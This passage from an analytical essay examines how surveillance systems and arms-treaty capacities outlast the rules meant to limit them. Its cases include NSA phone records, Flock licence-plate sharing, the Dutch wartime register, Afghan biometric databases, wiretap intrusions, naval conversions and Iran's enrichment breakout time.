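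The 2006 order allowed analysts to search the archive only from numbers for which there was "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to terrorism, and it required the NSA to destroy records after five years. But under the earlier presidential programme the agency had built an "alert list" that automatically compared incoming records with numbers of interest to analysts, and this kept running after the order. In January 2009 the list held nearly 18,000 numbers, of which fewer than 2,000 met the court's standard. The board found no bad faith and attributed the problem to the system's scale and complexity. The infrastructure had outlasted the policy it was built under, though in this case the new policy was stricter.

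### Did reform end the programme?

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, exposed the collection in June 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found no threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. In seven years it had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. When the records helped, they mostly supplied leads on people already under investigation or reassured officials that a foreign plot had no American connection.

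Congress replaced the programme in 2015 with the USA Freedom Act, under which the phone companies kept the records and the NSA could obtain only those within two hops of a court-approved target.

The collection was still very large, though no longer in bulk. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported in a later review that the NSA received more than 151 million call records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018, counting duplicates. The 2018 records covered more than 19 million phone numbers. The NSA had only 11 targets that year, according to the trade publication FCW, so the records covered an average of about 1.7 million numbers per target. If each target used one phone, reaching that many numbers in two hops would require each number to have been in touch with about 1,300 others. Few people have so many contacts, so business and marketing lines presumably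 account for much of the total.

The new arrangement never worked well. Two members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, wrote that errors in the data kept recurring despite the NSA's efforts to fix them, and that three years of operation had cost over $100 million. In 2019 the agency suspended the programme and decommissioned the equipment that gathered the records, according to *Statement of Chairman Adam Klein*. The Trump administration still asked Congress to make the legal authority permanent. Congress instead extended it by three months, to 15 March 2020, and then let it expire.

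The argument for crediting reform is that poor results had plainly not been enough to end the collection. It had produced next to nothing since 2006, yet the court kept renewing it. Then a leak made it public, and a 2015 law made the records harder to obtain and to use correctly. But the NSA switched the system off before Congress had decided anything, which suggests that it no longer much wanted the records. Both explanations can be true. The yield had always been low, and the agency noticed once the law made the programme harder to run. In that case, the outcome is poor evidence of what reform does to a programme the agencies prize. The agencies kept Section 702, for example, through several rounds of reform.

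The administration asked for permanent renewal of the legal authority. An unused authority takes almost no effort to keep, and if this one had been renewed, the NSA would have needed only to replace its equipment to start again. Because it lapsed, the NSA would also need new legal authority.

### Total Information Awareness

Congress has also tried to stop surveillance by cutting its funding. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began Total Information Awareness, a project to search government and commercial databases for signs of terrorist plots. The name alone alarmed people, and in September 2003 Congress cut off the project's funding. Friedman and Citron (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Surveillance*, include the episode in a history of congressional action on bulk data collection. They argue that legislators prefer to avoid confronting law enforcement but have ordered the collection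 to stop whenever events forced them to act.

The 2003 law made an exception for tools to analyse foreign intelligence, which were described in a classified annex. Parts of the research continued under other names within the intelligence agencies. The ban applied to a named project and its budget, but the capability consisted largely of software and the people who could write it, and both could move to other programs. Critics of the project still won something, because the agencies lost the single system that DARPA had proposed in public, and anyone who wanted to rebuild it would have had to do so in pieces and in secret. It is hard to judge how close they came, because the successor programs were secret.

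### A camera network with nationwide search

Licence-plate readers are an example of rerouting on a much larger scale, and with far less secrecy. *Records* (2025), an investigation by the Daily Herald, a newspaper in Everett, Washington, explains how the most widespread American network, Flock Safety's, operates. Founded in 2017, Flock had more than 80,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities by late 2025. Each camera photographs the back of every passing vehicle, and software makes the image searchable by plate, make, colour, body damage or bumper stickers. The company stores the data in the cloud for thirty days by default. Police can put a vehicle on a "hotlist" that alerts participating agencies when the vehicle passes a camera.

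A police department that buys cameras gets its own small network. If it switches on "nationwide lookup", any participating agency in the country can search that network, and the department can search all of theirs. This helps detectives trace a stolen car that has crossed a state line. It also means that a town of 20,000 people may let thousands of agencies search its cameras by changing one setting.

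Some states forbid the data sharing that such a search makes easy. Washington's Keep Washington Working Act of 2019 bars local police from providing "nonpublicly available information" to federal immigration authorities for civil immigration enforcement. Illinois law forbids sharing license plate data with out-of-state agencies for immigration enforcement. A 2015 California law lets public agencies share plate data only with other public agencies, and the state's attorney general interprets this as excluding federal and out-of-state agencies.

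The Washington wording suits cases where an immigration officer telephones and a local officer decides whether to answer. With nationwide lookup, nobody in the department answers individual requests. An administrator turned on the feature months earlier, and the system returns results to whoever searches. If leaving the search open counts as "providing" information, several departments may have broken the law without knowing it. Otherwise, the law has little effect on the systems that now hold much of the data.

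### Direct federal searches and searches by other police

The Herald obtained search logs from five cities in Snohomish County, north of Seattle. The Border Patrol appears at least 200 times in the May and June 2025 logs from Lake Stevens, Marysville and Mukilteo. The Department of Homeland Security appears at least 175 times between March and May, and the Postal Inspection Service at least 1,905 times between April and June. Mukilteo's cameras started working on 30 April, so the Border Patrol was searching them within two months. The only technical work was giving federal users accounts, since the cameras, the database and the search page already existed.

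Some of the searches in these counts found nothing, because Mill Creek had an account on the system long before its cameras went live in September, and Mukilteo's log also starts before its cameras did. A nationwide search presumably leaves an entry in the log of every network it reaches, so adding up the cities' logs would count some searches several times. The counts also don't show how many searches concerned immigration. The Postal Inspection Service, for example, had reportedly joined a task force on deportation, but it also investigates mail theft. The logs establish that federal agencies had access and used it, but for most of these entries it is an inference that they used it for civil immigration enforcement.

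Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, acknowledged in August 2025 that the company had run "limited pilots" with Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations, and said it had paused them. He also admitted that the company had communicated poorly and had not given federal users separate permissions that would comply with local law. A spokesperson later told The Daily Herald that Flock never enrols agencies in data sharing automatically, and that each agency controls its own data and can revoke access at any time.

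Mukilteo's police chief, Andy Illyn, said he knew nothing of the federal access until the University of Washington's Center for Human Rights published a report on 21 October. By then federal agencies had searched his city's data more than 1,000 times. He said Flock had written to him in August about system updates but had not mentioned that nationwide search gave the Border Patrol access to the city's cameras.

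Both accounts can be accurate. The department had turned on the feature, and the company had then added federal users to the group of agencies the feature served. The police had agreed to share data with a group whose membership the company controlled, so they formally controlled their data without knowing who was reading it.

Pausing the pilots did not end federal use, because an agent without an account can ask a police officer who has one to run a search. The Herald found hundreds of searches by out-of-state forces that appeared to serve federal agencies or immigration enforcement. Flock requires officers to enter a reason for each search, and some had typed "immigration", "ICE ERO" (the deportation branch of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, ICE) or "HSI assist". An entry of "immigration" is about as direct as evidence from such records can be. "HSI assist" is weaker evidence, because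 Homeland Security Investigations also pursues smuggling and other crimes. Many of these officers worked in states where helping with deportations is legal, so they broke no rule of their own, and Washington's law does not apply to police in other states.

All this came to light within months because of the logs, whereas the Census Bureau's unrecorded disclosure of 1943 stayed hidden for more than sixty years. But officers enter the reasons themselves, and those who have seen the news coverage can write "investigation" instead of the real reason.

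### Brokers, federal cameras and drug-task-force servers

Federal agencies can also get vehicle data without using a city's Flock account, most simply by buying it or obtaining it from another vendor. Friedman and Citron describe police agencies at every level acquiring personal data in bulk from private companies, with little regulation and sometimes with both sides agreeing to keep quiet about it. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have banned some of this, but the Senate did not take it up. Stanley (2026) writes in *Are Police in Your Community Laundering License Plate Data* that Motorola's Vigilant network still shares plate data directly with federal agencies. Stanley works for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against the cameras, and he gives no figures for how often immigration officers use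 Vigilant.

The federal government can also install cameras itself. Fry and Johnson (2026), in *He saw an abandoned trailer. Then, he uncovered a surveillance network*, report that California gave the Border Patrol and other federal agencies permits for plate readers on state highways in the last months of the Biden administration. As many as 40 were feeding federal databases by February 2026. A local man had found dozens of them near the border, in trailers and construction barrels. Privacy advocates say the arrangement conflicts with state law, while supporters say the cameras help find traffickers and missing children. Rules on sharing data do little here, because the federal agencies collect the data themselves instead of getting it from California police. The state allowed the equipment under one president, and within months another was in charge of it, which is close to the situation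 Church described in 1975.

State motor-vehicle registries are the least visible source. Marcos (2026), in *Stopping the DMV-to-DHS Data Pipeline*, a report for the University of Washington's Center for Human Rights, describes how immigration agents typically make a traffic stop. They go to a place they consider promising, pick out a car, look up its plate in the state registry to get the owner's name, and check the name against their own databases, all within minutes. The look-ups are well documented because agents have repeatedly described them in court. Marcos also says the stops appear to target Latino men, especially in construction or landscaping vehicles, but she relies on observers' accounts for this because no large-scale data on the ethnicity of those arrested are available.

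The vehicle registry is older than any camera network and was originally meant to tell the police who owned a car. Some states have also encouraged immigrants without legal status to apply for driving licences, promising to keep their details safe. An agent can look up a plate for a new reason by sending an ordinary query through the ordinary police channel, without breaking into anything or persuading a local officer to help.

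Another route for sharing plate data came to light in October 2026, through documents obtained by the technology site 404 Media and the creator of a website that tracks Flock searches. The documents concern the High Intensity Drug Trafficking Areas programme (HIDTA), which the White House's drug-policy office oversees through 33 regional bodies. According to Stanley's account of their findings, the programme copies plate data from local cameras, including Flock's, onto federal servers, where other federal, state and local agencies can access it. Georgia lets cities run plate readers along state roads only if they sign an agreement to send their data to the programme.

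The documents show that the route exists and that at least one state requires cities to use it, but not how many cities contribute. Stanley's own headline poses the central claim, that the data end up with ICE, as a question. Requests for records have not settled the matter. The Drug Enforcement Administration has argued in court that the programme's records fall outside the open-records laws, and a North Carolina sheriff's office has replied that the data are in a federal database in Houston. If immigration officers do have access, a city could turn off nationwide lookup, remove every federal agency from its sharing list and still supply them with data. Deleting images after thirty days would not help much either, because a city's deletion rule covers only its own copy.

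### What cities and states did

At first, many departments tried to tighten their use limits. Arlington, one of the Snohomish County cities, was sharing its network with the Border Patrol in July 2025. By September it had removed the agency from its list but kept the Postal Inspection Service. According to Stanley, Flock cancelled its direct contract with ICE. The company says it has invested substantially in compliance training for its customers. Several states passed laws against sharing plate data with the federal government, and legislators in Washington State began drafting the state's first statute on plate readers. Many states have also moved to restrict what data their motor-vehicle departments share.

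Then cities began to remove the system. The ACLU counts more than 200 that ended contracts with Flock or its competitors between January and September 2026, including more than three a day in August. They replaced a limit on use with a limit on capacity, which Stanley thinks is the only real solution because there will always be another way for the data to get out. His organisation would want the cameras gone anyway, but the Snohomish County records support his reasoning. A department that closed one path had no way to know about the next, and each new path took almost no technical work to open.

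Cities that cancel their cameras give up a tool that police in Snohomish County credit with significant falls in vehicle theft and with finding suspects. Their police departments also lose access to everyone else's cameras on the network. Drivers gain only limited privacy, since they still pass cameras in the next town and, near the border, cameras run by the federal government. A state can't shut down its motor-vehicle registry in the same way, because it has to know who owns the cars on its roads, so it can only limit who may look up a plate and for what reason.

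## Systems that pass to someone the rule does not bind

When a state limits who may look up a number plate, it assumes it will keep running the registry. The rule binds the state's officials, but anyone else who gains control of the registry can use it just as well. The fourth premise of the argument against use limits was that someone with access to a system will eventually have a motive to redirect it. In the American and Singaporean cases, the people with access stayed much the same, but their needs or their reading of the law changed. A system can also pass to someone who has long had a motive to redirect it but had no access.

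When a regime changes, control of a system passes openly. The new rulers take over the offices, often with the staff still in them, and give new orders. An intruder gets in secretly, while the rightful operator keeps running the system and believes that everyone is following the rule. Officials who see an army approaching may have time to remove or burn their records, but an intruder they haven't noticed gives them no such chance.

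### The Dutch population register

In the 1930s the Netherlands built one of the most thorough population registers in Europe. Municipalities kept a card for each resident, with details such as address, family, occupation and religion. In 1936 H. W. Methorst, the head of the national statistics office, and J. L. Lentz, a colleague at the inspectorate that oversaw the register, imagined data so complete that they would amount to a "paper human" (quoted in Young, *Administration II*). *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) describes Methorst's 1938 report on a system that would follow each person "from cradle to grave". He expected it to simplify municipal administration and help social research.

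After the German invasion of May 1940, the Dutch government went into exile and told its senior civil servants to stay and cooperate with the occupiers in the interests of the population. Lentz, who by then ran the inspectorate, stayed. The limit on the register had mostly been an assumption that a Dutch government would be using it, so nobody had to repeal a rule.

The occupiers defined Jews by descent, so the existing entry for religion did not give them the information they wanted. In January 1941 Arthur Seyss-Inquart, the head of the occupation regime, ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register within weeks. As far as is known, hardly anyone refused. *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) reports that 160,820 people registered and that the Nazis classed 140,001 of them as Jewish.

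Local officials copied the answers onto the population register and sent the forms to Lentz's inspectorate in The Hague. The inspectorate used them to make two copies of a separate card index of Jews, and gave one copy to the German office that chose people for deportation. The index took months to make, even with 25 typists from the Jewish Council, the body through which the Germans controlled the Jewish population. The German security police did not want to wait, so they demanded lists directly from the municipalities, province by province, and new ones in 1942. Lentz also set up a similar registration of Roma.

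Everyone aged 15 or over also had to carry an identity card, and the authorities stamped a "J" on the cards of Jews. According to the German history-teaching site Lernen aus der Geschichte, any policeman could then easily tell whether a passer-by was Jewish. The deportations began in July 1942, about eighteen months after the registration order. The Germans deported 107,000 Jews, of whom about 102,000 were murdered. The new use required another round of questions and a lot of typing, but no new technology, and the offices and trained clerks were already there.

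In March 1943 members of the Dutch resistance bombed the Amsterdam registry to stop the Germans from identifying Jews and others they wanted to arrest or send to forced labour. One of the organisers, the lawyer Lau Mazirel, objected on principle to the registration of personal information. The bombing destroyed only some of the records, and the Germans executed twelve of the participants. The bombing probably still saved many people, especially those with forged identity cards, because officials could no longer check a forgery against a card that had burned. But the deportations had already been under way for eight months, and two copies of the separate index of Jews were kept outside the building.

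### How much the register explains

About 74 per cent of the Jews in the Netherlands did not survive the occupation, compared with 38 per cent in Belgium and 25 per cent in France, according to *The Netherlands*, an essay by Griffioen and Zeller for the Anne Frank House. Antisemitism had been comparatively weak in the Netherlands before the war, so historians have looked for other explanations, and many have pointed to the register.

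The historian J. C. H. Blom, whose work Croes summarises, gave most weight to the efficiency of the Dutch bureaucracy, particularly its almost complete register and hard-to-forge identity cards. He argued that people in Belgium and France were more used to evading the authorities, which made the registers there worse. Seltzer and Anderson also think the register was critical. They note that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and suggest that the refugees had avoided registering.

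That last piece of evidence is doubtful, because if hardly anyone refused to register, refusal cannot explain much. Croes also found that German Jews, the largest group of foreigners, were no more likely to survive than Dutch Jews, except in Amsterdam, where some held posts on the Jewish Council and may have been able to protect others. Jews of other foreign nationalities survived at a higher rate, but he does not know why.

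Croes and his colleague Peter Tammes compared the lists that 306 municipalities had made for the Germans with a memorial book of the dead, and calculated what share of the people on each list had survived. The share was 52 per cent in Enschede, 25 per cent in Amsterdam and 12 per cent in Winschoten. Since every municipality had registered Jews in the same way, Croes concluded that registration could not explain the low national rate. This goes too far, because a practice that is the same in every town can lower survival in all of them, even though it cannot explain the differences between them. The differences do refute the idea that registration made a person's death certain.

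Comparing countries is a better test, because some had no registration or only a partial one. *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van joden* (Tammes, 2009) compared 21 occupied or collaborating countries and areas and found that registration by itself had no significant effect on the share of Jews who died. Belgium and France had registered their Jews too. Antwerp took on forty extra staff to do it, and the Paris police kept their register up to date. Where the Germans had no lists, they often used cruder methods. In the part of France that Italy had occupied, the SS seized men in the street and deported those who were circumcised. A survivor from Thrace, in northern Greece, thought the registration there had been unnecessary because everyone already knew who was Jewish.

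With twenty-one cases, however, a statistical test could easily miss a weak or moderate effect. Tammes tested the registration of Jews, whereas Blom's argument is partly about the general register and the identity cards, which made it hard to live under another name.

Other explanations concern the people who used the records. Griffioen and Zeller stress that the German police controlled the deportations in the Netherlands almost alone and kept people from hiding by granting tens of thousands of temporary exemptions, which they later withdrew. Networks to hide people developed only after the strikes of spring 1943, when most of the victims had already been deported. Croes points to the hunt for Jews in hiding, which caught at least 12,000 in the Netherlands and at most 8,240 in Belgium. Griffioen and Zeller consider his Dutch figure too high because it includes people punished for other offences,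 such as breaking the curfew.

These explanations are compatible with the register having played a part, since a system of exemptions is easier to run when the police know who everyone is and where they live. The register probably made the deportations quicker and less conspicuous, but nobody has shown how many more people would have lived without it. In the terms of the earlier model, it supplied part of what the forbidden use required, and the occupiers supplied the rest, including the police and the trains.

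### The databases left in Afghanistan

For twenty years, the United States and other donors paid for databases on the Afghan population. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* examined six of them after the Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021. The national identity-card system, e-Tazkira, combined iris scans, fingerprints and photographs with a person's religion, ethnicity, tribal links and profession. The government had processed more than six million applications for the card, according to BBC's *Afghanistan* (2021). A US military system held records on at least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan, including detainees and applicants for jobs on American bases. The Supreme Court's payroll listed the colour and number plates of judges' cars.

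The most sensitive system was probably the Afghan Personnel and Pay System (APPS), which the Pentagon funded from 2016 to stop wages going to soldiers who did not exist. MIT Technology Review's *The Afghan biometric databases abandoned to the Taliban* estimates that it held half a million records on members of the army and police, each with at least forty fields. These included the names of a recruit's father, uncles and grandfathers, and the two tribal elders who vouched for him. One police application form asked for the applicant's favourite fruit and vegetable. A person who worked on the system said that records stayed in it after people left the service, and that it had no deletion policy, even for a Taliban takeover.

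Human Rights Watch found no data-protection law in force in Afghanistan, and conceded that even a good one would not have guaranteed protection. Such a law could have limited how the old government's clerks used the records, but the Taliban would hardly have felt bound by it.

It is much less clear what the Taliban obtained. Military sources told The Intercept that the Taliban had captured some of the handheld scanners American troops used to enrol people (cited in National Security Archive, 2021). Most of the data from those devices was stored on remote servers, but two American service members told Human Rights Watch that each scanner could also hold several thousand profiles, including which US agency a person worked for. The Conversation's *The Taliban reportedly have control of US biometric devices* mentions a report that the Taliban lacked the skill to extract the data, and suggests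 that Pakistan's intelligence service might have helped them.

Accounts of what happened to APPS contradict each other. A UN employee said the Taliban had "unfettered access" to every government system, since they were now the government. A former government adviser told Human Rights Watch that ministry staff had lost access a week before Kabul fell, and that the ministry's technology officers believed the Americans had taken the servers out of the country. The Pentagon told MIT Technology Review that it had taken "prudent actions" and that the data were not at risk, but would not explain. If the adviser is right, someone protected the most dangerous database at the last moment by removing its servers.

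Some evidence suggests that the Taliban have used these systems. A former military commander told Human Rights Watch that Taliban fighters detained him in November 2021, took his fingerprints and scanned his irises with an American device. They said they would kill him if the check confirmed that he had been in the military, but they found no match and let him go. A judge said that Taliban members looked for her at her mother's house, an address she believed was recorded only in the Supreme Court's system. Other judges said that fingerprints had identified a colleague in Bamiyan when he tried to renew his passport.

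The commander's account is good evidence that the Taliban had a working scanner and wanted to use it, but the failed match is little evidence of which records they held. The judge's inference is weaker, since neighbours or relatives could have known the address. Human Rights Watch documented the killing or enforced disappearance of 47 former members of the security forces in the eleven weeks after the takeover. It did not trace these cases to a database, and the Taliban also had informers and paper lists.

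The Taliban may have been using such data in 2016, five years before the change of regime. That year they stopped a bus near Kunduz and killed 12 passengers, including soldiers, after checking identities with what witnesses described as a fingerprint scanner. A professor at the US Naval Postgraduate School suggested to MIT Technology Review that sympathetic insiders in Kabul had given them a database of military personnel.

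Some Afghans had seen the danger and concealed their work when they applied for identity cards. A former deputy commander gave his profession as farmer, and five of the judges whom Human Rights Watch interviewed also hid theirs. However, they could not hide their jobs from the office that paid their salaries.

### Wiretap functions in telephone networks

Telephone companies in most countries must be able to tap a customer's line when a court or another authority orders it. Modern exchanges therefore contain interception functions that copy calls to the police without the speakers noticing. The law limits who may order a tap, but anyone who gains control of the equipment can use it to copy calls.

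Unknown intruders took over the interception function that the manufacturer, Ericsson, had built into Vodafone Greece's exchanges. From mid-2004, shortly before the Athens Olympics, until March 2005, they used it to listen to the mobile phones of more than 100 people, including Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis, senior ministers and the mayor of Athens. The Greek police had not been able to use the function because Vodafone had not bought the additional software its staff needed to manage lawful taps. The government disclosed the affair in February 2006, and the Greek communications-privacy authority later fined the company €76 million.

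The Greek intruders needed no change in the law and no cooperation from the government, whose own leader was among the victims. A trustworthy operator is not enough when a system interests many outsiders, so the fourth premise has to count everyone who might gain access as well as those who already have it. If twenty foreign services and criminal groups each had an independent 1 per cent chance a year of wanting a system and breaking into it, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 18 per cent in a year and 87 per cent over ten years.

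In the United States, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires phone companies to build in the ability to carry out wiretaps. It also limits the use of that ability by requiring the companies to ensure that nobody activates a tap on their premises without legal authority and the involvement of a company employee.

In October 2024, newspapers reported that hackers linked to the Chinese state, whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had penetrated several American phone companies, including AT&T and Verizon. The following month, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, obtained the private communications of a limited number of people, most of them in government or politics, and copied some of the information that the police had requested under court orders. The reported targets included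 the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance, then running for president and vice-president. By the end of the year, the White House had counted nine affected companies.

A foreign intelligence service that sees the court-ordered material can learn whose phones the FBI is tapping, and so which of its agents are under suspicion. This harm is separate from the loss of privacy for the people under surveillance. Salt Typhoon is a less clear example than the Greek case, because the call records came from data that phone companies keep for ordinary business, and the public statements do not establish how far the hackers used the wiretap systems to eavesdrop.

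In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that CALEA required phone companies to secure their networks against unlawful access and interception. It also proposed making them certify each year that they had a plan for managing cybersecurity risks. In November 2025, under a new chairman, Brendan Carr, the commission voted two to one to rescind the ruling and withdraw the proposal. Carr argued that the ruling had misread the statute and that the companies had voluntarily agreed to strengthen their defences. Anna Gomez, who dissented, said that unenforceable agreements would not stop state-backed hackers.

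Carr may be right about the statute. Its text deals with interception on a carrier's premises and does not obviously create a general cybersecurity duty. A broad duty might also add more paperwork than security. But the FCC's broader reading of the companies' duty to protect the wiretap function lasted about ten months, and after the reversal they still had to maintain that function.

### What there is to steal

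One could argue that these cases show little about limits on use. Armies need payroll records and phone companies need billing records, and any useful system will be worth stealing. On this view, the payroll system was not to blame for the fall of Kabul, and the remedy is better security or perhaps a better army.

Designers decided how much data each system held, so the argument is wrong to treat a system as something that either exists or does not. It is right that no choice of data would have made these systems useless to an enemy. An earlier Afghan police payroll, which the UN Development Programme created in 2007, held names, ranks, bank details and the names of fathers and grandfathers, but no biometrics. Its successor, APPS, added much more, according to Human Rights Watch. Fingerprints had a plausible purpose, since they helped to expose invented soldiers. It is harder to see why the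 system had to keep records on the guarantors of people who had left the army years before.

Where the data are kept matters too. The German company that supplied the biometric checks for Afghanistan's 2019 presidential election kept the records itself, according to PBS's *U.S.-built databases, biometric data a potential tool of the Taliban*, so the Taliban could not capture them by taking a building in Kabul, although full printouts of the voter rolls had been made there. Poor connections between systems may also have limited what the Taliban could use. A 2019 American audit found that APPS was not directly linked to the finance ministry's computers and that its personnel files did not contain the biometrics themselves. An analyst at a watchdog group told MIT Technology Review that it was probably good if the system still did not work very well.

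Collecting less data protects people most when the next holder would find it hard to collect what is missing. The German occupiers had no record of everyone's grandparents, so they ordered people to supply the information, and nearly everybody obeyed. Leaving religion off the Dutch cards might therefore have made little difference, although an incomplete record of addresses would have made false answers and false names harder to detect. The Taliban could not expect former soldiers in hiding to come forward and give their fingerprints, so an existing fingerprint file would have been much harder for them to replace.

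The companies have less choice about wiretaps, because the law requires them to have the function. Legislators accepted the risk so that police could listen to suspects, which helps them investigate serious crime. In December 2024, while the phone companies were still trying to expel the hackers, American officials advised people to use encrypted messaging. If only the sender and recipient can decrypt a message, the phone company cannot read it, and neither can an intruder in its network or police who bring it a warrant.

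## Arms treaties that leave the means of production standing

Many arms treaties ban or cap a weapon but leave in place the shipyards, reactors or laboratories that could make it. These facilities make up a country's latent capacity. An occupying army or a hacker takes over a system that already works, but a government that wants a weapon it has promised not to have usually has to do some of the work itself, and how much depends on what the treaty let it keep. If the second premise of the argument against use limits is right, redirecting existing facilities takes less work than building new ones. For uranium, the amount of work saved can be calculated with a formula.

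In arms control, the saving in time usually matters more than the saving in money. Let *B* be the breakout time, *D* the time from the same decision until the other parties detect the breach, and *R* the time they then need for an effective response, such as sanctions, a military strike or a weapons programme of their own. An agreement is stable only if

*B* > *D* + *R*

If a party can build a weapon faster than the others can detect the breach, it can cheat and confront them with a finished weapon. Latent capacity shortens the time needed to build one, while inspections shorten the time needed to detect a breach. Timely detection is necessary but not sufficient, because the other parties may detect a breach in time and do nothing about it.

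### Warships built for conversion

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the battleships, battlecruisers and aircraft carriers of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, but did not restrict their shipyards, gun foundries or design offices. Some signatories had half-built battlecruisers (ships with a battleship's guns but less armour and more speed) that they would now have to scrap, so the treaty let each country finish two condemned hulls as carriers. The US Navy completed the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Japan chose the *Akagi* and *Amagi*, and when an earthquake wrecked the *Amagi* in 1923, it used the hull of the battleship *Kaga* instead.

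The treaty allowed the hulls to be converted into carriers. The negotiators did not want to waste them, and most admirals still thought of carriers as scouts and helpers for the battleships. Nineteen years after the treaty, two of the converted ships, the *Akagi* and *Kaga*, launched aircraft against Pearl Harbor. The treaty had moved capacity from battleships, which its drafters understood, to carriers, whose importance they misjudged.

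In the 1930s Japan began to design auxiliary ships that it could later convert into carriers. It built the *Taigei* and then laid down the *Tsurugizaki* and *Takasaki* as submarine tenders, ships that supply and repair submarines, because tenders did not count towards its carrier allowance. The shipyard completed the *Takasaki* directly as the carrier *Zuiho* in 1940. Converting the *Tsurugizaki* took about a year. The navy expected to convert the *Taigei* in three months, but it needed almost a year, partly because it had to replace the ship's diesel engines with turbines and partly because an American bomb hit the ship in dock. A large purpose-built carrier such as the *Shokaku* took more than three and a half years to build, though it carried over twice as many aircraft as one of the converted tenders.

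Japan's *Mogami*-class cruisers are a clear example of ships designed around a treaty. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 set separate limits for cruisers with guns larger than 6.1 inches and for those with guns of 6.1 inches or less. Japan had used up its allowance of the larger type, so it built four cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each, in turrets that a dockyard could replace with 8-inch ones. It also declared a displacement well below the true figure. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty, and the limits of both treaties lapsed at the end of 1936. Japan then needed only a refit to give each cruiser ten 8-inch guns, which it did in 1939 and 1940.

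These conversions support the second premise, but they did not give Japan a sudden advantage. The United States had answered the *Mogami* class with cruisers that carried fifteen 6-inch guns, which the treaty allowed. For the largest ships, latent capacity saved much less time. Japan laid down the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937, after the limits had expired, and did not commission it until December 1941. By then the United States also had new battleships. Foreign navies had years of warning that a battleship was being built, but they might not learn that a cruiser had new turrets until it left the dockyard.

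### Why most of the work comes early

Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Fuel for power stations usually needs 3 to 5 per cent, while a bomb typically uses about 90 per cent. Centrifuges raise the share by separating uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238, which makes up most of the rest. The same machines can make reactor fuel and bomb material, so a limit on enrichment mainly restricts how long operators run them and how they connect them.

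Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. If a plant turns *F* kilograms of feed into *P* kilograms of product and *T* kilograms of waste, known as tails, and the shares of uranium-235 in them are *f*, *p* and *t*, the work is

*P* · *V*(*p*) + *T* · *V*(*t*) − *F* · *V*(*f*), where *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

Since no uranium disappears, *F* = *P*(*p* − *t*) / (*f* − *t*) and *T* = *F* − *P*. Take 1 kg of product at 90 per cent, made from natural uranium at 0.711 per cent, with tails of 0.3 per cent. The plant needs 218.2 kg of feed and leaves 217.2 kg of tails. The values of *V* are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so the work comes to about 193 units. It is distributed very unevenly:

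| Enrichment reached | Uranium still in process | Work done so far | Share of total work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 218 kg | 0 units | 0% |
| 4% | 24.2 kg | 128 units | 66% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 174 units | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 188 units | 98% |
| 90% | 1 kg | 193 units | 100% |

Enriching uranium mostly means removing uranium-238. By the time the material reaches 4 per cent uranium-235, the plant has discarded 194 of the 217 kg it must discard to reach 90 per cent. A country with a stock of ordinary reactor fuel has done two thirds of the work for a bomb without breaking any rule against bombs. The table assumes that the waste contains the same proportion of uranium-235 at every stage. A government could finish sooner by leaving more uranium-235 in the waste, but it would get less bomb material from its stock.

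### Iran

Before its 2015 deal with six world powers, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed and several tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The American government estimated that Iran could make enough material for one bomb in two or three months. The deal aimed to lengthen this to a year. It let Iran enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, using 5,060 first-generation centrifuges, and keep no more than 300 kg of the product, weighed as uranium hexafluoride gas.

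The formula gives about the same answer. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, estimates that a first bomb might take 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. Producing that much takes roughly 5,360 units of enrichment work. Enriching the permitted stock, about 200 kg of uranium excluding fluorine, had already taken about 940 of those units. If each old centrifuge did 0.9 units a year, all 5,060 would have needed just under twelve months to do the rest.

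The 2015 nuclear deal treated Iran's two routes to a bomb differently. On the uranium route, Iran disconnected its surplus centrifuges and stored them under IAEA monitoring. On the plutonium route, it removed the core vessel of its unfinished reactor at Arak and filled it with concrete. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then exceeded them step by step, bringing centrifuges back from storage and adding faster models. It began enriching uranium to 60 per cent in April 2021. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran needed about twelve days to make one bomb's worth of material. American officials thought that turning the material into a usable weapon would take another several months.

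The Arak reactor had still not started when Israel bombed it in June 2025. This is weak evidence that filling a reactor core with concrete is a better safeguard than putting centrifuges in storage, because Iran had less reason to hurry with plutonium once its centrifuges were running again. The head of Iran's atomic agency also claimed in 2019 that the country had secretly bought spare tubes for the core, which, if true, made the concrete filling easier to reverse than it looked.

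A breakout time of twelve days puts the agreement under strain even if nobody breaks out. Inspectors who visit almost daily might detect enrichment to 90 per cent within a few days, but a response would have to follow almost at once. Governments that doubt they can respond in time have a motive to attack first. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, when, as far as inspectors knew, Iran had not enriched its 60 per cent uranium any further. They began attacking Iran again on 28 February 2026.

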